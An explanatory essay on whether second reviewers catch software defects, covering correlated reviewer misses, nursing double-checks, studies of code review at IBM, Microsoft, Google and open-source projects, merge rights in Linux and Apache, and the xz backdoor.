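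The experiment used one problem and programs of at most about 1,000 lines, and most of the students had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson said the result might not extend to other programs, but noted that the student with the most experience of this kind of software had made several of the same mistakes as the others. Advocates of the method attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Butler and Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that where software must almost never fail, no experiment can justify assuming that separately written versions fail independently.

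A second version, or a second reviewer, can still be useful. In Knight and Leveson's published counts, about 92% of the tests that made any program fail made only one fail. But the shared failures show that multiplying two small probabilities of failure can badly overstate the benefit. The question has practical interest again because, as The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) observes, AI has made it cheap to write many versions of a program, and AI models may share blind spots too.

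Knight and Leveson pointed out that hardware engineers look for ways in which several components could fail together and change the designs accordingly, rather than relying on chance to make the components different. A team can do something similar with reviewers by asking one to compare the arithmetic with the contract and another to work out what happens if the payment network goes down halfway through. The correlation between their misses can even become negative when each reviewer concentrates on what the other neglects. At a correlation of −0.25, two reviewers who each miss 40% of defective changes would together let through 10 in 100, compared with 16 in 100 if their misses were independent.

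### Expecting someone else to check

A reviewer who knows that a colleague will also read the change may read it a little less carefully, and this can be rational. Sah showed that a screener whose approval is final should typically apply a stricter standard than one whose approvals must pass another check.

A second reviewer adds no benefit if each reviewer relaxes too much because the other is there. If having a colleague raises each reviewer's miss rate from 40% to 63%, two independent reviewers will together miss 63% of 63%, or about 40 of every 100 defective changes. This is the same as one reviewer working alone. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, a rise to about 52% is enough to cancel the benefit.

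Hospitals have more experience of this than software companies because many require two nurses to check certain medicines before giving them. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* (2018) describes a classic comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses with double-checking and 2.98 with single-checking. If the check accounts for the whole difference, the second nurse prevented about 29% of the errors, compared with the 60% that a reviewer catches in the example above. The researchers who made the comparison doubted that such a small effect mattered to patients.

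More recent evidence is less encouraging. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses on nine wards of a children's hospital. The nurses nearly always carried out the double-checks that the rules required, but rarely independently. Usually one nurse told the other something that could influence the answer, such as the dose they had just worked out. These "primed" checks did not reduce the number or severity of errors compared with a single nurse checking alone. The average double-check took 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours for every 1,000 doses.

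Errors were fewer and less serious when nurses double-checked without being required to, according to PSL hub's summary of the study (2020). Nurses may take a check more seriously when they have decided for themselves that a dose needs it. But the nurses who volunteered for extra checks may also have been more careful already, and these two explanations are hard to separate in an observational study.

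*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* (2024), an ethnography of children's wards, suggests how the second check deteriorates. Its observers judged the primed checks "performative at best". One nurse saw no reason to repeat the whole process for a dose that had not changed in three shifts: "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". A developer who approves the tenth routine update to the same configuration file probably reasons the same way.

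It is less clear that the nurses were careless *because* a colleague was also checking. In *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 14 studies of why nurses follow or neglect double-checking rules and how hospitals have tried to improve this. They suggest that double-checking can shift responsibility from one nurse to the other, which is plausible, but they did not measure it. Interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse also lead to hasty or missing checks, and junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague. The hospital studies more strongly support a slightly different objection, that a checker who starts from someone else's answer tends to repeat it. This priming pushes the correlation r in the formula towards 1, even if the second checker is trying hard.

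Code review can easily prime a second reviewer, who sees the author's account of the change and perhaps a colleague's approval, and may then read the diff to confirm them. Reviewers could avoid some of this by reading the contract and the diff first and writing down any concerns before looking at the other comments, though two reviewers will then sometimes make the same comment.

### When a second reviewer is worth the delay

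Whether to add a second reviewer depends on how much harm an escaped defect does. Suppose that each review takes half anhour, that the author loses another hour to broken concentration and stalled work while waiting for it, and that an author needs two hours to get a good change approved after a reviewer wrongly sends it back.

For the same 1,000 changes, the first review takes about 1,590 hours and stops 60 defective changes. This is worthwhile if the average defect would lose the company more than about 27 hours of work. The second reviewer reads only the 895 changes that the first approved. This second review takes about 1,430 hours and stops another 24 defective changes if the two reviewers judge independently, so it is worthwhile if the average defect would lose the company more than about 60 hours. If the correlation between the reviewers is 0.5, for good changes as well as defective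 ones, the second reviewer stops only 12 defective changes, and the threshold rises to about 115 hours.

Real miss rates and delays will differ from these, but a second reviewer will usually be harder to justify than the first, because fewer defects remain and the wait is just as long. Requiring one for every change is therefore likely to be wasteful. A spelling mistake on a help page will never create 115 hours of work, but an error in the fee calculation could if the company charges every customer the wrong amount and has to pay them back. Zhao and colleagues similarly recommend that hospitals reserve independent double-checks for the riskier situations and provide enough staff to do them properly.

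Who reviews a change matters as much as how many people review it. A second reviewer from the same team, with the same understanding of refunds, may catch few of the defects the first missed. Someone from the finance department who knows the contracts may catch more, even if they read code more slowly. If nobody suitable is available, the company can ask the first reviewer to spend longer on the change. An extra half hour that lowered that reviewer's miss rate from 40% to 28% would stop as many defective changes as adding a second reviewer with a correlation of 0.5, and the author would not have to wait for another reviewer.

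## What studies of code review have measured

The 40% miss rate in the examples above is made up. Researchers have studied real reviews since the 1970s, mostly to learn whether reviewers find defects and whether review spreads knowledge of the code through a team. Few have asked whether a colleague finds more defects than the author would by carefully rereading the change. The fallibility argument depends on the colleague finding more, so an organisation that bars authors from approving their own changes is relying partly on a claim that researchers have hardly tested.

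### Inspections at IBM

In *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development*, Fagan (1976) described a formal review that programmers had been using for about three years. An inspection normally involved four people: a moderator who ran the meeting, the designer who had planned the program, the coder who had turned the plan into code, and the tester who was responsible for testing it. If one person had both designed and coded the program, that person attended as the designer and a programmer from a similar project took the coder's role. If the same person had also tested it, another programmer came as the tester.

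The moderator had to be a competent programmer but did not need to be an expert on the program. Fagan recommended choosing one from an unrelated project, to preserve objectivity. The designer or coder who owned the material usually led the looser meetings that Fagan called walk-throughs. An author who leads the meeting can unintentionally hurry past a doubtful passage, or spend the meeting defending it. The moderator of an inspection also had to confirm afterwards that the author had dealt with every error. If the corrections affected more than 5% of the material, the whole team inspected all of it again. Someone other than the author therefore decided when the code could move to the next stage, much as a reviewer does today by approving a pull request.

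In Fagan's inspections, the team members first read the material alone. At the meeting, one of them paraphrased it aloud, covering every branch of the logic, while the others looked for errors. They recorded each error without trying to solve it, and stopped after two hours because people found fewer errors after that. Fagan's planning figures for operating-system code were 125 lines an hour for preparation and 150 for the meeting. At those rates, four people would spend about 59 person-hours on 1,000 lines before anyone corrected anything. Later researchers doubted that the team needed to meet, partly because meetings slowed projects down.

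In one systems project, inspections found about two thirds of the errors reported during development. In a program of 4,439 statements written by two programmers at the insurer Aetna, inspections found 82% of the errors. Testing found the other 18%, and nobody reported an error in the first six months of use. The Aetna project took 46.5 programmer-days, including inspection meetings, compared with the 62 predicted by the company's estimating software.

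These figures are too high to use as a guide to modern code review. They combine design and code inspections, and Fagan did not give the share for code alone. Inspectors also saw the code after it first compiled but before the coder tested it, so, unlike many reviewers today, they could find mistakes that ordinary tests would otherwise have caught first. The totals also leave out errors that nobody ever noticed. Fagan warned that the results were not representative of every situation.

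Fagan also insisted that managers should never use inspection results to judge a programmer's performance, and reported finding no case of a manager doing so. If managers had done so, colleagues would have had a reason to record fewer errors, as in Tirole's model.

### Lighter review at Microsoft and Google

Most companies gave up inspections, or never adopted them, because they took so long. Bacchelli and Bird (2013), in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, studied what replaced them at Microsoft, where programmers chose their reviewers and discussed changes through an online tool, CodeFlow. Bacchelli and Bird watched and interviewed 17 employees, surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers, and sorted 570 review comments by subject.

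Among the programmers, 44% reviewed code mainly to find defects, and 39% mainly to improve it in other ways, such as making it easier to read. But only 14% of the comments concerned defects, while 29% suggested other improvements. Most of the defects were small logic errors, such as a case the author had not considered. Comments about the overall design were rare, though managers had hoped for them.

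Bacchelli and Bird concluded that review finds defects less often than people expect. The 14% is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because it is a share of comments, not of the defects in the code. If a reviewer found the only defect in a change and also made six remarks about variable names, the share would still be 14%. The sample also left out discussions with only one comment, so it excluded cases where a reviewer pointed out a mistake and the author fixed it without replying. Nobody knew how many defects the changes contained, so the study cannot give a miss rate or contradict Fagan's 82%.

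The interviews are more informative about why reviewers miss things. Reviewers said their main difficulty was understanding the change, and programmers rated finding defects as the purpose of review that needed the most understanding. In the survey, 91% said unfamiliar files took longer to review, and 82% said reviewers who knew the files gave different, mostly deeper, feedback. One senior developer had seen reviewers comment on formatting while missing security problems. These findings are a reason not to assign reviewers purely at random.

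Some managers gave a reason closer to the incentive argument. They wanted a team in which nobody could "secretly" make changes that might break the code or alter what it did. The survey recorded this motive but did not test whether review prevented such changes.

*Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) examined the lightweight process at Google, which requires review of every change to its main codebase. The study used records of about 9 million reviewed changes from 2014 to 2016, along with 12 interviews and a survey. The median change modified 24 lines, and more than a tenth of changes modified only one line. Fewer than a quarter had more than one reviewer. The median review took under four hours from start to finish, compared with about 15 to 20 hours in three Microsoft projects that other researchers had measured. More than 80% of changes needed at most one round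 of corrections.

The median Google developer wrote about three changes a week and reviewed four. Developers spent a mean of 3.2 hours a week reviewing, and a median of 2.6. The median suggests very roughly 40 minutes per change, which is close to the half hour assumed in the earlier examples.

Sadowski and colleagues also asked developers about a change they had recently put through review. All 44 who replied considered code review at Google valuable in general, but only two said that the comments on that change had found a bug. Two out of 44 is consistent with a true rate of about 0.5% to 15%. On a day when Google merges 20,000 changes, reviewers would catch between about 100 and 3,000 bugs at those rates. The sample is far too small to show whether review at Google catches many defects or few, but it does show that developers can value review even when it finds no bug in their latest change.

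One of Google's first employees, who introduced code review there, told the researchers that it was mainly meant to make developers write code that other people could understand and to ensure that more than one person knew each part of it, rather than to catch bugs.

There is some evidence that review spreads knowledge of the code. Google developers see clearly more files when reviewing is counted along with editing, and the number grows during their first year and a half. Developers who joined within the past year typically receive more than twice as many comments per change as longer-serving colleagues. Sadowski and colleagues interpret the decline as a sign that developers learn from review, but it could also mean that reviewers trust senior colleagues more and read their code less closely. Opening a file is also only a rough measure of knowing it. A better test would be whether a reviewer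 can repair the code while its author is on holiday, which neither company's study tried.

### Whether reviewed code has fewer defects later

If review works, reviewed code should have fewer defects after release. In *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation*, McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014) looked for this effect in four releases of three open-source projects: Qt (a toolkit for building applications), VTK (3D graphics) and ITK (image analysis). For each directory of code, they measured review coverage, the share of changes reviewed before the release, and counted the defects that developers fixed in the six months after it.

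Their published counts allow a simple comparison between directories where every change went through review and all the others.

| Release | Fully reviewed directories with a later defect | Other directories with a later defect |
|---|---|---|
| Qt 5.0.0 | 222 of 1,201 (18%) | 32 of 138 (23%) |
| Qt 5.1.0 | 131 of 1,175 (11%) | 56 of 162 (35%) |
| VTK 5.10.0 | 1 of 8 (13%) | 14 of 162 (9%) |
| ITK 4.3.0 | 20 of 125 (16%) | 4 of 93 (4%) |

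Only Qt 5.1.0 shows a large difference in favour of review, and ITK shows a large one against it. But a large directory that dozens of people edit will have more defects than a small one that nobody touches, however carefully people review it. McIntosh and colleagues therefore used regression, a statistical method, to estimate how defects vary with review coverage among directories that are alike in other measured respects, such as size, earlier defects and the number of occasional contributors.

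After this adjustment, higher coverage was associated with significantly fewer defects in Qt 5.0.0 and VTK, but not in Qt 5.1.0 or ITK. The release with the clearest difference in the raw counts no longer showed a significant difference, while two releases with little or no raw difference now did. The result therefore depends heavily on which other factors the calculation includes.

The model predicted at least one defect after release in a typical Qt 5.0.0 directory if people had reviewed less than 60% of its changes. Such estimates sound larger than they are because the researchers rounded every positive prediction up to the next whole number, so a predicted 0.1 defects counted as one.

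Reviewers had examined no more than 10% of the changes to Qt's serial port code, and many defects appeared after release. Developers had begun writing this code before the project adopted its review tool, in an area for experimental work with lax rules. The defects may have come from the missing reviews, the code being experimental, or both.

McIntosh and colleagues then examined whether reviewers had taken an active part in the directories with full review coverage. They excluded VTK because it had too few such directories. In the remaining three releases, directories where more changes passed review without discussion had more defects. Hasty reviews, at more than 200 lines an hour, were associated with more defects only in Qt 5.1.0.

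In a later version of the study, *An Empirical Study of the Impact of Modern Code Review Practices*, McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2015) added the reviewers' expertise and again found a significant link with quality. In *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?*, Krutauz, Dey and colleagues (2020) tried to reproduce it with the original Qt data, then applied the same method to six releases of Google's Chrome browser.

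One study of Qt and Chrome found that measures of code review added almost nothing to models explaining defects. For Qt 5.0, a model with the review measures explained 62% of the variation in defects, and one without them explained 61%. For Qt 5.1, the figures were 66% and 64%. Individual review measures were also inconsistent; the length of discussions, for example, seemed influential in both Qt releases but not in Chrome. Earlier defects and the number of contributors were better predictors, although their importance also varied between releases.

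The disagreement is partly about what counts as a result. McIntosh and colleagues tested whether a review measure improved the model by more than chance would explain, and even a small improvement can pass that test in a set of more than 1,000 directories. Krutauz and colleagues looked at how much the measure improved the model. McIntosh, with whom they discussed their findings, did not expect review measures to explain more than the traditional ones.

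The rest comes largely from measures that rise and fall together. A busy directory has more authors, more changes, more reviews and more past defects. Researchers usually drop some of these measures before fitting a model, and different choices give different results. For example, the earlier study dropped past defects from its Qt 5.0 model as redundant, while Krutauz and colleagues kept them and found them significant. A measure of review can look important because it is correlated with something the researcher left out.

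Krutauz and colleagues built Bayesian networks, which are diagrams showing which measures directly predict one another. In the network for all the releases combined, only past defects, size and the number of occasional contributors were directly linked to later defects. Review was linked indirectly. For instance, directories with more undiscussed changes tended to have more past defects, which were in turn linked to later defects.

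Review may still affect defects, because adjusting for past defects can hide a real effect. Suppose that for years the team responsible for the fee calculation has approved changes without reading them. Its directory will have many past defects and many future ones. A model that includes past defects can predict the future ones without any information about review, even if careless review caused both.

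Riskier code also gets more reviews. In one Chrome release, directories with at least 36 reviews had a 70% chance of a later defect, compared with 18% for those with fewer than 10. The reviews presumably did not cause the defects, since busy directories had more of both.

Neither study shows what would happen if a project stopped reviewing code. Developers had reviewed 98% of the changes in Qt 5.0.0, and Chrome required review of every change. Krutauz and colleagues had no measure of coverage, so they did not retest the original finding about it. Their result is most useful to managers deciding which directories to test before a release, who should look at where defects appeared last time rather than how much reviewers discussed the changes. Measuring what review prevents would require assigning it to some changes and not others, which few companies would allow for code that handles payments.

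### Security flaws

Reviewers seldom discuss security. Only 5 of the 570 Microsoft comments concerned it, as did about 1% of review comments in a study of Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. *Identifying the characteristics of vulnerable code changes* (2014) found 413 vulnerable changes in a search of 267,046 review requests from 10 open-source projects, or about 1 in 650, and concluded that reviewers can identify common kinds of vulnerability. The search cannot show what share they miss, because nobody knows how many vulnerable changes went unrecognised.

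To measure what reviewers miss, researchers need code whose flaws they already know. In 2013, researchers reported hiring 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities of three common types. One type was SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands where the program expects ordinary text. None of the developers found all seven vulnerabilities, and the more experienced developers did not necessarily do better.

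Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so some of their apparent skill may have been a greater readiness to report flaws. The test was harder than everyday review in that the developers had to examine a whole application they had never seen, whereas a reviewer usually reads a few dozen lines in a familiar one. But they also knew they were looking for security flaws, which made the test easier.

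Ordinary reviewers often aren't looking for security flaws. Braz and Bacchelli (2022) interviewed 10 professional developers and surveyed 182 practitioners, and found that most did not at first mention security when describing what they focus on in a review. An obvious remedy is to remind reviewers to consider security. In one online experiment, 146 participants, most of them software developers, reviewed code that failed to check its input properly, then reviewed it again after the experimenters warned them about the flaw.

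A significant number of those who had missed the flaw found it after the warning. Many others still missed it, especially when the code did not resemble a well-known form of attack. Everyone received the warning, so there was no comparison group, and part of the improvement may have come from reading the code twice. The warning was also more specific than one a real reviewer would get, because nobody knows beforehand which flaw to mention.

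Reviewers probably find more problems when they are asked about a particular danger. A reviewer asked to work out what a fee calculation does with a negative payment is more likely to find the problem than one asked to confirm that the change is "secure". Fagan's inspectors used checklists of the most common errors from recent inspections, with clues for spotting each one. Later studies of formal inspections generally found that checklists helped. It is less clear whether they help people find security flaws in ordinary pull requests.

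The Chromium researchers also found early signs that reviews by more than two people caught more security problems. The theory of independent checks would predict this, but a team may also send a change to more reviewers because it already looks dangerous. Reviews with more people would then catch more problems even if the additional reviewers found none.

### A colleague compared with a careful author

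In an IBM comparison by Fagan, code that had gone through inspections had 38% fewer errors per thousand lines in later testing than code that had gone through walk-throughs. A moderator led the inspections, while the author usually led the walk-throughs. The difference can't be attributed to who led the review, because inspections also had trained moderators, fixed roles, checklists and a follow-up, any of which could explain it. Colleagues read the code in both cases, so the comparison did not test review against an author working alone.

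The data from Qt and ITK include changes that only their own author approved. In Qt 5.0.0, directories with a larger share of these had significantly more defects after release, and the model predicted as many as five in a directory where authors had approved at least 84% of the changes themselves. The link was not significant in Qt 5.1.0 or ITK. Krutauz and colleagues also used the Qt data and found that self-approval had little influence.

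Even a consistent link between self-approval and defects would not show that self-approval itself causes defects. McIntosh and colleagues treated self-approved changes as essentially unreviewed, and many of them probably were, since an author who approves a change a minute after finishing it has not reviewed it carefully. Authors may also approve their own work when a repair is urgent or nobody else understands the code, and both circumstances make defects more likely.

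A fair experiment comparing authors with colleagues as reviewers would give both equal time. The developer who wrote the fee fix would put it aside for a day, then spend 40 minutes checking it against the contract with a checklist. A colleague would spend 40 minutes on the same change with the same checklist, and the experimenters would count how many known defects each found. The experiment would need many changes, and the defects would need to include misunderstood requirements as well as slips, because colleagues should have the greatest advantage in finding misunderstandings. Authors might do better than expected on slips, since they know the code and the developers at Microsoft found unfamiliar code hard to review.

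If authors found mistakes in their own code as well as their colleagues do, a company worried only about honest mistakes could let them approve their own routine changes after a careful second reading, and save the hours they now spend waiting for review. It would still lose the deterrent against theft, and only the author would learn how the new code works.

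## Why merging is a right of its own

Even if authors could check their own code as well as their colleagues do, somebody would still have to decide whether to merge it. That decision depends partly on things that aren't in the diff. Suppose a developer at the payment company writes a feature that shows fees in 40 currencies, and a reviewer finds no mistakes in it. The company may not want it, because its customers use only two currencies. Or it may want to wait until next month, after the accountants have closed the books. The feature may use a function that a colleague renamed an hour ago, in which case each change is correct by itself but the two don't work together. And somebody will have to keep the feature working for years, perhaps after its author has left.

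These decisions usually fall to a *maintainer*, who is responsible for a project or part of it and holds the merge right. Maintainers can refuse code that works. In the Tukaani Project's review notes on the xz compression software, the maintainer Lasse Collin recalled additions that had nothing technically wrong with them but he thought were useless. He accepted them only because the contributor kept insisting.

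### Linux: a chain of maintainers

Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, send each change, called a patch, to a mailing list, where others review it. The kernel documentation's *How the development process works* describes code divided into subsystems, such as networking, most of which have a maintainer. Only Linus Torvalds can merge code into the main version of the kernel, so a subsystem maintainer who accepts a patch adds it to their own copy and then asks him to "pull" it, along with many others.

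A merge window opens every two or three months for about two weeks, and a new feature that misses it normally waits for the next one. Before the window opens, a shared preview called linux-next combines the patches that maintainers have collected so that developers can find conflicts.

Torvalds cannot read everything he merges into the Linux kernel. A typical release contains about 13,000 changes, and nearly 1,000 arrive each day during the merge window. In one older release, he directly chose 112 of more than 9,500 patches. He sometimes looks closely at the others, but he generally trusts the subsystem maintainers, who may in turn trust maintainers below them. His merge is therefore mostly a decision about whose judgement to accept, and when. A subsystem maintainer can add their own patch to their copy of the kernel, and the next person who has to agree to it may not read it.

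Each Linux kernel patch carries a record of the people who handled it. According to the kernel documentation's *Submitting patches*, the author adds a "Signed-off-by" line, which states that they have the right to contribute the code. Every maintainer who passes the patch on adds another, so the lines show its route to Torvalds. A separate "Reviewed-by" line records a review, which a sign-off does not imply. The reviewer states that they carried out a technical review, consider the patch worthwhile and know of no problem that should keep it out, but they don't guarantee that it works.

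### Apache: review before or after the commit

The Apache Software Foundation is a non-profit organisation that oversees many open-source projects. Its projects give the merge right to *committers*, whom they choose from their regular contributors. The foundation's *ASF Glossary* describes two policies for how committers may use this right.

Under *commit-then-review*, a committer writes a change and puts it into the shared code, and colleagues review it afterwards. Any committer can veto the change by giving a valid technical reason. Nobody can outvote a veto, and unless the objector withdraws it, the project has to undo the change. The Apache Software Foundation's *Guide for new project committers* advises newcomers to be more careful than before, since they can now change things without review.

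Under *review-then-commit*, a change needs approval before it is committed. The Apache Software Foundation generally requires three votes in favour and no veto, and a vote in favour strongly implies that the voter has tested the patch. Some projects require less, such as Apache Hive, which lets committers merge their own changes after one other committer approves.

The policies differ most when nobody reviews a change, because it stays out under review-then-commit but stays in under commit-then-review. The glossary acknowledges that reviewing afterwards may let more bugs through, but recommends it for rapid prototyping, where waiting does more harm than a reversible mistake. Commit-then-review would be a poor choice for the fee calculation, because customers could lose money before anyone read the change.

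At the Apache Software Foundation, committers who can merge code alone still need other people's approval to release it to the public. A release manager, usually a committer, prepares and signs a package, and at least three members of the project's management committee must vote for it. The release manager may cast one of these votes, so at least two other people have to agree. The foundation's release policy requires each of these voters to download the package, check its signatures and compile it on their own hardware. According to the foundation's *Release Creation Process*, the release is "just a set of files prepared by an individual" until the vote passes.

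### Google and GitLab: approval by area

Sadowski and colleagues describe how Google divides authority over its main codebase by directory. Any developer may propose a change, but one of the directory's *code owners* must approve it. Someone involved in the change must also hold what Google calls readability, a certificate in the programming language used. An owner can judge whether the team wants the change and is willing to maintain it, and the certificate concerns whether other developers will be able to read it.

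One reviewer can meet both requirements. Even if the author is an owner and has the certificate, Google expects a colleague to review the change. Once the change has the approvals it needs, the author submits it to the shared code.

At GitLab, a reviewer usually examines a change before a maintainer does. Under its current guidelines, a change also needs a product designer's approval if it affects what users see, a product manager's if it adds a new service, and a lawyer's if it adds a library under an unfamiliar licence. Many of these specialists judge whether GitLab should have the change at all, which a programmer may be poorly placed to decide.

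The last required approver normally merges the change. An older version of GitLab's guidelines assigned merging to the last maintainer to approve. The current version also allows an author with merge rights to merge the change if the last approver hasn't set it to merge automatically.

### When the author presses the button

A rule against acting alone can still let authors merge their own changes, as Google, GitLab and Apache Hive do. The author is only carrying out a decision that someone else has agreed to, much as an employee might post a cheque after a manager has signed it. The author may still choose when to merge, and could pick a bad time, such as Friday evening. Otherwise the duties remain separate, as long as the author merges exactly what the other person approved.

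An author who edits the rounding fix after its approval could merge a line that nobody else has read. Having a different person merge it would not help if that person trusted the approval and didn't check for later edits.

The remedy is to attach each approval to one exact version. Git, which most projects use to record their code, makes this practical because it calculates an identifier for each version from its contents, so any edit changes the identifier. The repository can compare the approved identifier with the one about to be merged and block the merge if they differ. The Apache Software Foundation says that each of its release votes likewise covers a single package that nobody may alter afterwards.

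Strict matching is irritating when an author only wants to correct a spelling mistake. GitLab and Linux both have practices that rely on the author's honesty. GitLab suggests that reviewers with only optional suggestions consider approving before they hand the change back. This saves a round of review but invites the author to edit approved code. In Linux, authors copy "Reviewed-by" lines into the next version of a patch themselves, and should remove them if the patch has changed substantially.

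An exact match still doesn't guarantee that the merged software works, because the shared code may have changed since the review. GitLab generally requires new tests if the last ones began before the approval and the change affects code that runs on its servers. Maintainers may skip this if they tested the change together with the shared code within the past 16 hours. The limit is a compromise, since another merge could break the combination within minutes.

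### What the pull request changed for outsiders

People without the merge right have always had to ask somebody who has it to merge their work. An outsider could email a patch, and a maintainer who wanted it had to copy it into a repository, test it and commit it. With Git, the outsider could also ask the maintainer to pull the work from another copy of the code, as Linux maintainers ask Torvalds to do.

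In 2008, GitHub introduced the pull request, which let developers use its website to ask for their changes to be merged. GitHub's *Code review in the age of AI* says that the original merge button would not work without another developer's approval. This is doubtful, because even now GitHub requires approval only if an administrator turns that setting on.

The pull request let strangers offer a finished change in public, next to the discussion about it, without first earning access to the shared code. *Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) reports that xz attracted contributions from experienced new developers after it moved from a mailing list to GitHub in December 2022. But the pull request made proposing a change much easier than deciding whether to accept it. If a project with two maintainers receives 50 pull requests a week instead of 5, the same two people have to decide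 which changes they want and will be able to maintain.

### The xz backdoor

On 29 March 2024, Andres Freund, a developer at Microsoft, disclosed an attack on xz in a message titled *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*. Many Linux systems include xz's library, liblzma. The attack targeted OpenSSH, a program for logging in to servers remotely. OpenSSH does not use liblzma itself, but Debian, Fedora and some other distributions (packaged versions of Linux) modify OpenSSH in a way that loads the library. On those systems, anyone with the right secret key could run commands on a server without logging in.

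*Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) begins in October 2021, when someone using the name Jia Tan sent a harmless patch to the xz mailing list. Collin, who had maintained xz since 2009, merged the first of Tan's patches in February 2022. From that April, people calling themselves Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens complained that xz was moving too slowly and urged Collin to hand it over. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems limited what he could do, and that xz was an unpaid hobby. By the end of June he was calling Tan "practically a co-maintainer already". The complainers' email addresses don't seem to have appeared anywhere else, so the attacker probably invented both people.

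Tan was merging changes directly by 30 December 2022, and in March 2023 built and published a release for the first time. Two days later, Tan arranged to receive the reports from a Google service that automatically looks for bugs in xz. In January 2024, Tan moved the project's website to GitHub, which gave Tan control of the site.

Tan could now write a change and merge it without approval, as The Intercept (2024) reported. Tan could then build and sign the package that distributions download, and would be among the first to hear of any problems. Collin kept sole control of the project's older website and repository server, according to the Tukaani Project, but Tan needed neither to publish a release.

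The attack came in two parts. Tan merged the first on 23 February 2024, adding compressed files to a folder of test data with most of the backdoor disguised inside them. A compression project needs damaged and unusual files to test against. The folder's documentation had explained, long before Tan arrived, that many of its files were handmade and had no source code.

The other part was an altered build script, one of the files that tell a computer how to turn source code into a working program. Tan included it in version 5.6.0, which he published the next day. When a distribution compiled the package, the script extracted the hidden code and inserted it into liblzma. The altered script was never in the repository, but its presence in the package was not suspicious because the tools that prepare an xz release normally add several such scripts, including an unaltered version of this one.

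A person who reviewed every change in the repository would therefore have seen some opaque test files and nothing that activated them. The Tukaani Project describes those files as harmless without the missing script. Someone who read the script in the package could have noticed that it did something strange with a test file, but would have had to decode the file to find out what. Freund discovered the backdoor after noticing that logins used too much computing power. In his test, a failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3.

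Przymus and Durieux count eight malicious commits, but say that Tan does not appear to have exploited write access to the repository. That is hard to accept, because the test files containing the hidden code had to get into the repository. Tan used the merge right to put them there and control of the release to activate the code. Other attackers have needed only control of the release. *Not In My Git Yard* (2026) describes a tampered package of vsFTPd, a file-transfer program, that gave full control of a server to anyone who entered ":)" as their username.

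Requiring Collin's approval for every change might not have stopped Tan. Collin's review notes show that he had often read Tan's work closely, corrected it and sometimes reversed it. But Tan was good at supplying innocent reasons for changes. When Collin mentioned a technical setting, his remark "gave a good excuse to update something in the backdoor code". Another of Tan's changes added a full stop to a build file, which disabled the check for Landlock, a Linux security feature. The repository lists Collin as the committer of that change. He later found no sign that anyone had forged committer records, so he probably committed the change himself and missed the full stop.

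Having someone other than Tan build the release would have helped more. If Collin had built version 5.6.0 from the repository, his tools would have added the ordinary script and the backdoor would have stayed inactive. Tan would have had to put the activating code in the repository too, where others could read it.

### Projects with one maintainer

Before Tan arrived, xz had one maintainer. Przymus and Durieux note that some other very widely used software also has only one. If nobody else can judge the code, requiring a second person's approval would stop all work on it.

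Collin followed the usual advice and found a second maintainer. This made xz less safe, because either of them could now merge and release alone. Suppose each maintainer has a 1% chance of being malicious. If each can act alone, the chance that at least one could plant a backdoor is about 2%. If both had to agree, and an honest maintainer always recognised an attack, the chance would be 0.01%. The Landlock change suggests that honest maintainers don't always recognise attacks. Requiring both to agree would also halt the project whenever one of them was ill, and Collin had wanted help partly because of his health.

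Careful vetting is another option. Participants at a government meeting on software security, described in *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026), thought it important to know who develops the software they use. A company can check an employee's identity, but xz's maintainer had little to go on except Tan's work, and nearly all of it was useful. Most of it was documentation and translations, which built Tan's reputation without attracting much scrutiny. In November 2021, Tan had also submitted a change to another project, libarchive, that replaced a function with a less secure one. Its maintainers approved and merged the change, according to *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024), though it is uncertain whether the change was related to the xz attack.

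A lone maintainer can at least give other people time to object. Apache calls this *lazy consensus*. A developer announces a change and commits it if nobody objects within, say, three days. This takes little effort, but it protects users only if somebody competent reads the announcement.

For many small projects, the distributions are the nearest thing to an independent second person. Debian and Fedora decide for themselves when to adopt a new version, so Tan could only ask. Tan emailed a Fedora developer and filed a request with Ubuntu, while someone calling themselves Hans Jansen, whose earlier patches had prepared the way for the backdoor, asked Debian to update. Distributions also test new versions before releasing them to most users. When Freund raised the alarm, less than five weeks after the release of 5.6.0, the backdoor had mostly reached test versions of distributions, and Przymus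 and Durieux know of no case of anyone using it.

Distributions can also stop relying on packages that a maintainer has built. Arch Linux began building xz directly from its repository on the day Freund privately reported the backdoor. Another approach is the *reproducible build*, in which anyone who compiles the same source code in the same way gets an identical program. Outsiders can then check that a published program matches the public code, even if one person wrote, merged and released it. This check would not expose a backdoor entirely in the public code, so somebody still has to read that code.

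Collin did most of that reading for xz afterwards, going through almost three years of commits. He published the finished notes and a clean release on 29 May 2024. A long-standing contributor who also worked on the Gentoo distribution became xz's second maintainer.

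## What standards require and how repositories enforce it

Volunteers like xz's maintainers can decide who approves a change. The card payment company has less freedom. The card industry and the company's business customers expect it to control changes to its software, and it faces the same expectation under the law if it sells shares on an American exchange. Most of the documents that set these expectations don't mention pull requests, and several don't require a second person to read each change. Auditors and companies have made many of these practices customary.

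### From financial statements to code

The US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404 requires management to take responsibility for the company's controls over financial reporting and to assess every year whether they work. At larger companies, the outside auditor must also report on those controls. The section does not mention software, programmers or code review.

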